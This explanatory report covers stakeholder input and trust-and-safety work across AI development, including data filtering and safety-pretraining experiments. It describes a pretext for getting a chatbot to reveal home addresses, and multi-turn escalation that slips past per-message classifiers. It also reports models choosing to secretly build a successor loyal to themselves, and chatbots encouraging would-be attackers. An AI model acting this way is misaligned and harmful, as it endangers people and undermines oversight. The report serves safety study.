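# Stakeholder input and trust and safety work in AI model development

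## What do stakeholder input, trust and safety, and the development lifecycle mean?

In AI development, stakeholder input is the information, judgement or decisions that a developer takes from people outside the team building a model. A stakeholder is any person or organisation with an interest in the system or affected by it, whether or not they use it. Trust and safety is the work of writing rules against abuse of an online service, detecting breaches, enforcing the rules and hearing appeals. It developed at companies such as eBay and Facebook, years before chatbots. The development lifecycle is the series of stages from choosing a model's purpose to updating the model after release.

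People who urge developers to do more consultation and more trust and safety work usually argue that this work should begin at the start of development, because the team has already settled most of what matters by release. This claim is hard to check because "input" can mean anything from an online survey to a veto, and "the start" can mean any of several stages.

### The stages of development

Suppose a company is building a general-purpose chatbot, one with more uses than the company can list in advance. Some users will ask it to find a named person's address. Most want to reach an old friend or serve court papers, but a few are looking for a former partner who has gone into hiding.

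At the purpose stage, the company decides whether to build a product, what it should be, and whom it is for. Interviews and focus groups can help at this stage, according to *Guidance for Inclusive AI* from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups. They may show that nobody needs an AI product. Outsiders have less to discuss when the model is general-purpose, because they cannot object to a use that no one has named yet.

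The team next prepares the data, choosing which text and images to collect, what to remove and who will label them. In the example, it decides whether to keep address listings and leaked customer records. Outsiders can supply material, object to the use of their own material, or do the labelling. Labelling takes local knowledge, because a word that is obscene in one region may be harmless in another.

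Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. To train a language model, the computer repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its guess with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers decide how large the model will be, how long to train it and in what proportions to mix the data sources. Hardly anyone outside the company influences this stage except through the data, and mistakes can be expensive to fix because the developers may have to train the model again.

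Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. In one common method, raters (people paid to judge model outputs) compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Whether the chatbot gives out an address therefore depends partly on who the raters are, what instructions they follow, and how the developer handles their disagreements.

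Those instructions often come from a behaviour specification, the developer's written account of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Developers write it before or alongside post-training. Because it is in ordinary language, outsiders can easily contribute to it. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting of AI researchers and practitioners, suggest that a community could write such guidelines for its own region, train its own reward model, or supply sample requests with the answers it would want. They warn that guidelines and reward models leave an intermediary between the community and the model. They also suspect that sample answers may shape behaviour more effectively than a written constitution, but do not test this.

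In testing, the team decides which faults to look for and how much failure to accept. Testing includes red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model produce harmful output to find faults. A worker at a women's refuge might think to test the model by posing as a courier with a parcel to deliver, an approach that might not occur to an engineer.

At release, the company decides who gets the model, under what terms and with what filters. The filters are usually classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as permitted and prohibited, and they check both requests and answers. Business customers and regulators have some leverage at this point. If the company publishes the model's internal numbers for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

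Monitoring involves deciding what to record, whose complaints to accept and what counts as an incident. Updating involves deciding how to respond, such as by adding a filter, doing another round of post-training or withdrawing the model. Outsiders can serve on review panels, or report incidents if they have a way to do so. Partnership on AI observes that much research with users happens only after a company has largely designed or already released the product, when it may be too late for the people affected to change anything substantial.

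### Who the stakeholders are

Users operate the system. Customers pay for it and may not be the users, as when a bank puts the chatbot on its website. Domain experts know the field in which the harm would occur, and here they include family lawyers and advocates for victims of domestic violence. An affected non-user does not operate the system but bears its consequences, like the person in hiding whose address the chatbot gives out. That person has no account and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The general public is the largest group and has the smallest stake, and a developer usually reaches it through a sample.

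These groups can want opposite things. François and colleagues compare the problem to car safety, where some standards focus on the driver while others also protect pedestrians, and a larger vehicle may please its buyers but endanger everyone else on the road. They argue that discussions of AI safety focus too much on the direct user. Ordinary product research has a similar bias, since it tends to look for the average user among the largest group of customers. Partnership on AI recommends seeking out people far from the average, including gay people in countries where same-sex relationships are illegal.

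Companies often consult experts in place of affected non-users because they can find experts and sign confidentiality agreements with them. This substitution is reasonable but imperfect, since an advocate and a survivor may want different rules, and survivors may disagree with each other.

### How much say they have

Participation also varies in degree. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a paper on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how far citizens determined the result. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism, in which people may speak or advise but officials keep the decision. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

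Under consultation, the chatbot company surveys its users and interviews some refuge workers about its rule on home addresses, then writes the rule itself. It may follow the advice or ignore it. Arnstein's example of the abuse of consultation is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a federal grant proposal that residents had not helped draft. An official told the 300 people present that the meeting was itself participation, and asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic.

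Under partnership, the company and a network of refuges would sit on a joint committee, and neither could change the agreed rule alone. The network would need money for its own technical advisers. Residents in Philadelphia won a similar arrangement. They got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and organising, and the right to hold back any plan until the two sides had settled their differences.

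With delegated power, the refuges and survivors would hold most of the seats, and the company would have to persuade them to accept a looser rule. In New Haven, residents who had come to distrust consultation later obtained eleven of the twenty-one board seats and control of $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant, though the city council kept a final veto.

Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how much power citizens hold, which is an imperfect guide to results. Planners in Denver saw that local storekeepers overcharged poor residents and assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Although the residents were only consulted, the planners replaced the lessons with new credit institutions. Arnstein conceded that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs and that neither citizens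 nor officials are a uniform bloc. The ladder is also harder to apply to AI, because her citizens lived in one neighbourhood and could threaten to oppose a grant, whereas the people affected by a general-purpose model may live in a hundred countries and have no organisation in common.

### Trust and safety, and how it differs from alignment

The phrase "trust and safety" has two standard uses, according to Shulruff and Menking's *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026). It can mean the teams at internet companies that protect users from harm, or the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, "often using products the way they are designed to work". For example, a fraudster who lists nonexistent goods on an auction site and a stalker who asks a chatbot a politely worded question are both using the product as designed, so there may be no software fault to repair.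 Shulruff and Menking, who interviewed 47 people in the field, also stress that most of them are not content moderators, the staff who review individual posts. The work extends to marketplaces, dating apps and location trackers. An international standard, ISO's *The safe framework* (2025), likewise covers risks from both content and conduct.

*From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) traces how the idea of trust and safety developed at eBay between 1995 and 2007. The founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted buyers and sellers to police one another, while Meg Whitman, who later ran the company, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" under central rules. Trust and safety reconciled the two approaches by presenting company control as protection for users, and other platforms adopted it. In Guarna's account, trust and safety work has served corporate needs as well as users from the beginning.

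Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the field's professional association. Owners of individual websites deleted comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit. Social media increased the scale of the work, and by the mid-2010s the largest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing it, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. New laws gave companies further reasons to invest, and some teams began to work on prevention, for instance by warning people before they posted something abusive. More recently, Citron and Waldman report, companies have dismissed trust and safety staff, and the remaining work has moved towards legal compliance.

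Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, and the dangers they consider may not involve a malicious user. *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos's teaching slides for a Stanford course, associates alignment with the question "Will AI kill us?" and a horizon of 4 to 25 years, and trust and safety with the question "How is AI being misused?" and the present day. The difference in horizon is less convincing than the difference in questions, since a model that disregards its instructions can do damage now.

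Trust and safety work overlaps with alignment in post-training, where both shape the model's behavior. A trust and safety specialist may know what the rule on home addresses should be, but getting a model to follow it, even in requests that nobody foresaw, is an alignment problem. Platform staff mostly judge what users have already written, while a chatbot's developer can train the model to follow a rule before anyone asks a question it covers.

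The two communities have had less contact than this overlap suggests. The World Economic Forum (2024), reporting on a session at a trust and safety conference, gave the example of AI teams that assemble datasets without knowing the established procedures for handling illegal content. A practitioner who had worked at TikTok similarly complains in Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that many problems in AI safety resemble ones that platforms spent two decades on, yet the two communities mostly talk separately.

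### How wider input is supposed to reduce harm

One attempt to connect these areas was the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 people attended from companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, from universities, and from research and advocacy groups. Twelve of them had spent six weeks writing a 40-page briefing. The convening published a research agenda, a map of safety tools for developers who build on open models (models that others can download and adapt), and a survey of content filters. The agenda contributed to the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025.

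Participatory input in safety systems was one of the agenda's five directions. François and colleagues ask where in development the public could make safety tools fit particular communities better, and propose entry points from datasets to incident reports. Most of the discussion concerned the steps after pretraining because the organisers had chosen to focus on people who build applications. The attendance list in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* includes no trade union, patient group or neighbourhood organisation. The proceedings, however, list the lack of ways for the most affected communities to take part as one of the field's gaps.

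The case for participation in the proceedings, and in much of the wider debate, contains three separate routes to less harm.

One way stakeholder input helps is by giving developers knowledge they lack, such as a refuge worker's knowledge of how abusers find people. This can work on a low rung of Arnstein's ladder, as it did in Denver, so long as someone listens and has time to act.

Another argument is about catching errors. François and colleagues say that complex systems benefit from several independent layers of review, and the arithmetic supports this if the layers are in fact independent. Suppose each of three reviewers overlooks one fault in five. If their oversights are unrelated, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If they share a background and overlook the same things, the figure stays at 20 per cent, and the second and third reviewers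 add nothing. Reviewers can therefore help without knowing more than the developer, as long as they make different mistakes.

The remaining way participation can prevent harm is by giving affected people power over the decision. A company collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm, so it may go ahead even when it knows the risk. People who would bear the harm have a reason to refuse, but their refusal counts only if they hold some of the decision-making power, which requires participation at the level of partnership or above. François and colleagues also defend a voice for affected people on democratic grounds. That argument would hold even if participation prevented no harm, so it isn't evidence that participation prevents harm.

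All three routes have to change a decision, then the model, and then the amount of harm, and each step can be checked. If refuge workers advise the chatbot company and it tightens its written rule, the advice had an effect only if the company was not about to tighten the rule anyway. The trained model may still give out addresses to anyone who mentions a parcel, so the next check is to put the same requests to versions trained with and without the new rule. Even if the model does refuse, harm may not fall, because stalkers may turn to a search engine, and a tenant with a legitimate claim can no longer find the landlord.

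Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. Suppose, for illustration, that advice changed the decision half the time, a changed decision changed the model half the time, and a changed model reduced harm half the time. Then one consultation in eight would reduce harm this way. A company can also put a filter around an unchanged model, in which case the second step is a change to the filter, or decide against building the product, which removes the second step.

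## Does acting early in development reduce harm more than acting late?

The case for acting early rests on two claims. The first is that early choices limit later ones. If the chatbot company leaves leaked customer records in its training data, the post-training team must teach the model not to recite home addresses, the product team must build a filter, and the support team must handle complaints about whatever gets past both. The second claim is that nobody has to suppress a capability the model never learned. If the model was never trained on the records, a stalker cannot get it to recite them, even with a convincing story about delivering a parcel.

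Language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and it is hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Post-training can teach a model to decline a request without removing the underlying knowledge, and anyone who downloads the model can train it further until it stops declining. Some developers therefore clean the data before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting duplicate passages, which a model is more likely to memorise, and removing sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data.

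The standard objection to acting early comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. A company sorting web pages for an early language model could have guessed that leaked records would cause trouble, but it would have had more difficulty guessing that people would one day give the model a search engine and ask it to track someone down. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that stay easy to correct. For a chatbot, that might mean watching how people use it before letting anyone download it.

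### Do late fixes cost more?

A familiar rule in software engineering is that a fault can cost a hundred times more to fix late in a project than early. If the same is true of AI, it might be worth acting early on even a poor guess about future harms.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the rule to its sources and then tested it. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work, which drew on large systems built in the 1970s at companies such as IBM. One later report listed nine sources for the rule, but only Boehm's book was based on real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

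For their own test, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 software projects run between 2006 and 2014 at 45 organisations in six countries. The projects included banking systems and medical devices, and most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. Developers logged their working time in minutes. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed, then compared this figure for faults introduced at the same stage but removed at different stages.

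The median time to fix a fault introduced during design rose from 11 minutes in the first design review to 14 minutes in acceptance testing, the final check with users. For coding faults, it rose from 10 minutes to 16. Faults in the requirements went from 13 minutes to 33 if they survived until the team combined its code with other people's, but individual times varied so widely that this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning faults, which took 8 minutes in the requirements review and 24 minutes once developers were testing individual pieces of code. That threefold increase is worth avoiding, but it is far smaller than a hundredfold increase.

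However, the records end at delivery, the point where people who worry about AI expect costs to jump. At an earlier workshop, engineers from Toshiba and IBM said that fixing a fault after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early on large projects, but they did not publish the underlying data. All 171 projects followed a working method with a lot of early review, which may have caught the worst faults before they could spread. Two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed the method.

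It is also doubtful how far any of this applies to a language model. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but no single line in a language model holds a home address, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers. How much a delay matters therefore depends on the kind of fix. The chatbot company can change a written instruction to its model in minutes and add a filter in days or weeks, but reliably removing knowledge may require pretraining the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its pretraining runs used about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips, for models far smaller than commercial ones.

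### Removing knowledge before training

The best evidence for acting early comes from experiments that filter particular subjects out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They tried to keep the models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon, and tested this with a published set of fairly harmless questions on related topics. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. They compared the filtered models with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, and with versions of that model that had received safeguards in post-training.

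On questions that did not show a list of possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further, as someone who had downloaded one could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also wore off those safeguards, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training and did not measurably lower the models' scores on tests of other subjects.

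O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the collection they used and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. A more basic weakness they found is that the filtered models could use the answer when a prompt included a passage containing it. One of the post-training safeguards blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage together. For the chatbot company, removing leaked records from the data does little if the chatbot can find the same address through a search engine.

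Filtering out individual words and phrases can also be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text, some without the medical documents, and some with only the medical words and phrases blanked out. Blanking out words did less damage to biology for the same loss of medicine. An unfiltered model could match the largest model trained this way at predicting medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered models on biology, with no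 loss in other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than the ones tested. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering did not make a model harder to control. When they trained the models to decline medical questions, the model whose training data had words blanked out declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests.

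Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, a DNA model, did not train on the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and ESM3-open, a protein model, did not train on a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), it was an open question whether the findings from language models would carry over to models like these.

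In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what to remove without asking anyone who might suffer the harm or lose the information. Mistakes at this stage are also hard to fix. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filters can carry cultural biases and that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. Suppose the chatbot company filters out pages about stalking, including a refuge's advice on how to keep a new address secret. The company may learn of the mistake only after release, when restoring the advice would require more training. A refuge worker who saw a sample of the discarded pages before training could have caught the mistake with little effort.

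### Why filtering works less well on behaviour

Removing bad examples does not reliably produce a well-behaved model. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and used it to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave every model the same kind of safety post-training. To mimic how a business customer might adapt a model, they trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, then counted how often they complied with harmful requests.

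The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied 38.8 per cent of the time. The one pretrained only on the safest text did worse, at 43.8 per cent. Maini and colleagues think the second model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

The models improved when the researchers rewrote harmful passages instead of deleting them. Adding versions that explained why the material was harmful reduced compliance with harmful requests to 33.6 per cent. Adding conversations in which an assistant refused such requests reduced it to 25.1 per cent, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 20 per cent. To reach the lowest figure, 8.4 per cent, the researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, then had the model avoid wording likely to lead to the tag.

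Before the mathematics training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, so a company that tested them then would have seen little difference between them. The safer models did about as well as the ordinary one on standard tests of ability. The paper is less clear about whether the safer models refused more harmless requests, since its introduction mentions a modest effect and its results section reports none.

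O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits both these results and their own. They suggest that precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove it by removing those documents. A general tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, does not depend on any particular fact, and the model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. If they are right, the chatbot company should delete the leaked records but keep the news reports and court judgments about stalkers, which could help the model recognise a stalker's request.

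### When in training should safety work begin?

Developers who teach behaviour during pretraining still have to choose when to start. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested three starting points in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same methods and model size as Maini and colleagues. They introduced the rewritten passages and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, or after 60 per cent. Each model saw only safe text before its starting point, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

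With ordinary text generation, starting 20 or 60 per cent of the way through usually produced the safest models, and after further training on mathematics, starting at around 20 per cent was best. When the model used the harmfulness tags to steer its answers, starting at the beginning was generally better, although a later start made the model more resistant to automated attacks. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Starting at the beginning did not reduce ability, with an average test score of 37.2 per cent against 35.6 per cent for the 60 per cent start. The models that started earlier were also trained on more safety material, so the experiment does not completely separate timing from quantity, but more material did not consistently make a model safer.

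Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by acting late in pretraining. They tested whether stories about AI systems affect how a model behaves by asking it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as secretly building a successor loyal to itself. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data, reduced it to 9 per cent.

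After post-training, the model that had seen these documents throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time. Another model saw about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, and chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time. The researchers trained each version only once, so the gap may be chance. If it is, a developer could improve a finished pretrained model without starting again. The additions lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were much simpler than real work.

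The order of training material can matter even when initial tests show no difference. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and gave each a different final batch of pretraining text. After the first round of post-training, a copy that had finished on ordinary web text and one that had finished on safety material refused harmful requests about equally often. A second round, aimed at making answers more helpful in general, lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety copy.

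The safety material protected the model only when it came last in training, and the effect almost disappeared when that final batch was a tiny share of all the training. The material that worked showed harmful situations, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. But another copy of the model was trained last on writing about how AI should behave, including material from OpenAI's Model Spec, and gained little or no protection. A behaviour specification may need worked examples to have much effect on a model.

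Safety training that starts in pretraining and continues afterwards can work better than post-training alone. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a model that learned to comment on the safety of text at both stages. It recognised 91 per cent of unsafe answers, against 80 per cent for a model that learned to comment only in post-training. It raised slightly more false alarms, but its habit of commenting on safety was harder to erase with further training.

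The strongest evidence against relying on early training comes from larger models. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models of up to 110 billion parameters and trained them on 190 million tokens of documents to follow a charter when choosing crews for trading ships in a fictional world. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when the researchers repeated the second stage with 164 examples, 2 per cent of the total, in which the cheaper crew was chosen over the one the charter required.

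That model could still recite the charter, and it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Models also had trouble following rules they had read about but never practised. In the largest model, the early documents raised compliance with such rules from 19 to 53 per cent, so the model still broke them almost half the time. Baines and colleagues caution that their training may differ from what leading companies do.

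Training on 164 contrary examples was enough to override a trained preference, while 300 million tokens of further training did not fully restore the missing biology knowledge in O'Brien's models. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that a developer can remove knowledge early and expect it to stay out, but needs to keep checking behaviour. For example, refuge workers might help write the chatbot company's rule on home addresses before post-training. If the company later trained the model on sales conversations in which staff readily looked up customers' addresses, the model might still state the rule correctly while breaking it.

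### Abuse images in training data

Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case for acting at the data stage. The harm is well known, possessing the images is illegal in most countries, and online platforms were detecting known examples long before image generators appeared.

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to images, with captions. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 suspected abuse images among the links, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists from child protection organisations to remove 2,236 links.

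The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million of the links, so checking a sample by hand would probably have missed them. Platforms deal with this problem by comparing files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the Stanford researchers used the same method. LAION's case resembles the World Economic Forum's example of the gap between AI teams and trust and safety staff. It also shows the limits of acting late, because cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it or the copies that people had downloaded.

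In April 2024, Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a responsible technology nonprofit network, published Safety by Design principles for generative AI. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to the principles, which cover three stages. During development, companies should keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, report any they find, and test throughout whether a model can produce it. They should also address the risk that a model trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content will combine the two. At deployment, they should look for abusive requests and outputs, and assess models before hosting them. After deployment, they should remove access to tools made for abuse, respond to new abuse and keep investing in better protection.

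The commitments are voluntary and hard for outsiders to check. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had published by mid-2025 about filtering harmful material from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what it had removed, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. The review concerned harmful material in general. The companies may well have kept their promises on abuse images, but outsiders cannot confirm that from what they have published.

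### Which harms suit early action?

Early action works best against harms that people can name in advance and that depend on specific material few users need. Examples of such material include abuse images, leaked personal records and some details of dangerous biology, though removing the biology may make the model less useful to honest researchers. The case for acting early is even stronger if the developer plans to let people download the model. The people to consult at this stage are those who already know the material, such as child protection workers and victims of data leaks.

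Collingridge's objection has more force when the harm depends on who is asking and why. A court official and a violent former partner may ask for a home address in the same words. Filtering the training data cannot separate these requests, and the company may not discover the parcel story until somebody uses it. The company can ask refuge workers to test the model before release, but it will also need a way for people to report what the testers missed, and staff with the authority to act on the reports. If it runs the chatbot on its own computers, the other half of the dilemma is weaker, because it can change a rule or a filter for every user at once.

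Teaching a model how to behave falls between these cases. The experiments support starting during pretraining, though not always at the very beginning, and testing again after every later round of training. However, they measured answers to test questions and did not track whether users came to less harm. They also compared technical methods chosen by researchers, so they support early safety work more directly than early consultation.

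## What do platform trust and safety teams do, and what carries over to AI models?

When filtering the training data cannot prevent a harm, a developer has to rely on rules and enforcement. AI companies have borrowed many of their methods for this from online platforms, where a user posts something, other people see it and the company can take it down. None of this is true of a picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation.

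Most large platforms ban non-consensual intimate images, which are nude or sexual pictures made or shared without the consent of the person shown. To see how the procedure works, suppose a photo-sharing platform has this rule, and the chatbot company adopts it when it adds a tool for making and editing pictures.

The closest thing to a shared description of the work is the Safe Framework of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, a group of technology companies founded in 2021. Tews (2026) explains in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* that before the framework, organisations and agencies had adopted their own, often conflicting, standards. The framework has five commitments: to consider abuse while developing a product, make rules through a process the company can explain, enforce those rules, keep improving the methods, and tell the public what the company does. ISO/IEC,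 a partnership of two standards bodies, published the framework in June 2025 as a full international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, which is available for free.

The standard consists of recommendations, and a company could follow them all without showing that harm had fallen. It is meant for organisations that offer a public-facing digital product or service and do trust and safety work on it. A company that runs a public chatbot seems to qualify, but one that only publishes a model for download is a less obvious fit. Companies further from the user, such as web hosts and domain registries, are also taking an interest. eco (2026), reporting on a webinar for them, presents the framework as a common reference for decisions that the EU's Digital Services Act leaves to companies.

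### Reviewing the product and writing the rule

Before a feature goes live, a platform's staff review how a stalker, a fraudster or a bored teenager would use it. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, advises them to start this review at the earliest possible stage. For riskier products, it suggests a formal assessment before launch and another whenever a high-risk feature changes. If the photo platform plans to add private albums, a reviewer might point out that a man could share pictures of a former girlfriend with forty friends, none of whom is likely to report them. The team could then let people report an album they do not belong to, or limit the number of guests.

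The chatbot company has to consider what its tool could make, as well as what users might bring to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for an image model, notes that without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including sexual ones. A developer can test for this by trying to make the tool undress people in photographs, using pictures of adults who have agreed to the test.

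Testing whether a model will generate sexual images of children is harder. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that American law forbids red teaming a model with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, so a developer cannot request such an image to see whether the model produces it. The developer can still filter the training data, and Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes screening out sexual content involving children or adults.

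The written rule needs examples, because reviewers will disagree about how to apply a bare ban on intimate images. They need to know whether a topless picture from a public beach counts, and whether it matters that only the face is real. A platform's rule can also cover more than the law does. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 trust and safety experts. One of them had helped a man facing sexual blackmail over an AI-generated picture of himself. The picture was legal in the country that hosted it, but it broke the platform's rules, which was enough to have it taken down.

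The chatbot company has to write its rule into terms of use for customers, a behaviour specification for the model and labelling instructions for its classifiers, and these versions can become inconsistent. One remedy is a classifier that applies the written policy directly. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes testing a downloadable classifier that receives several written policies along with the text it has to judge. A company using such a classifier can change a rule by editing the policy.

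Consent is a harder problem. The platform can hear from the person pictured if they complain, but the image tool has only a photograph and a request, and neither shows whether that person agreed. The company will probably have to ban sexual edits of all real people, even when adults ask to edit pictures of themselves.

### Finding the pictures

On a platform, the victim or a friend may come across the picture and report it. OpenAI's guide recommends a visible reporting button that sends reports to a monitored queue, with enough information for a reviewer to make a decision. Reports are much less useful for an image tool, because at first only the user who asked for the picture sees it. The victim may find out weeks later, when it turns up in a group chat, and may never learn which tool made it.

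Platforms use digital fingerprints called perceptual hashes to recognise known pictures. To make one, the software reduces an image to a small grid, records the pattern of light and dark, and turns the pattern into a short string of digits. Resizing or compressing the image barely changes the string, so the software treats two strings as a match if they differ in only a few places. It also needs a list of known images to compare against. For intimate pictures of adults, StopNCII.org calculates the hash on the victim's device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, so the victim does not have to show anyone the picture.

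Matching works well when the same pictures reappear. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that several hundred thousand images of child abuse have historically circulated repeatedly. But an image generator makes a new picture each time. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, points out that a new picture matches no existing hash. A photo that a user uploads to have the person in it undressed probably won't be on a list either, since it may be an ordinary holiday photo.

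Matching is still useful for checking training data and uploads. OpenAI has found users uploading child abuse images and asking the model to describe them in detail. Matching can also catch a generated image when it reappears. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, now offers companies a list of hashes for AI-generated abuse images.

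For new material, companies depend on classifiers. A platform runs them on what users post, while a model developer can check both the request and the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks the text and images going into the image tool and blocks generation if they break a rule. It then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This gives the developer an advantage over the platform, because a picture blocked at this point never reaches anyone. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models may have to check the output themselves. OpenAI explains in its instructions for them that it can return moderation scores with generated text, but the model writes the text regardless, and the business has to look at the scores before displaying it.

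A conversation can break the rule even if no single message does. A user might upload a colleague's photograph and ask for a cartoon version, then a beach setting, then a smaller swimsuit, and finally a realistic style. A classifier that checks each message separately may approve every step. OpenAI has seen users try to draw its models into sexual roleplay and stories involving minors, and it uses context-aware classifiers as well as checks on individual prompts.

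In other cases there is no prohibited item. An expert on violent extremism told Kelley and colleagues that some chatbots designed to be supportive had encouraged users who said they wanted to carry out an attack. A platform moderator looking for extremist propaganda in those conversations might have found none.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the items it flags can be harmless. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are prohibited. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the prohibited images and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 95 prohibited images and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are correct.

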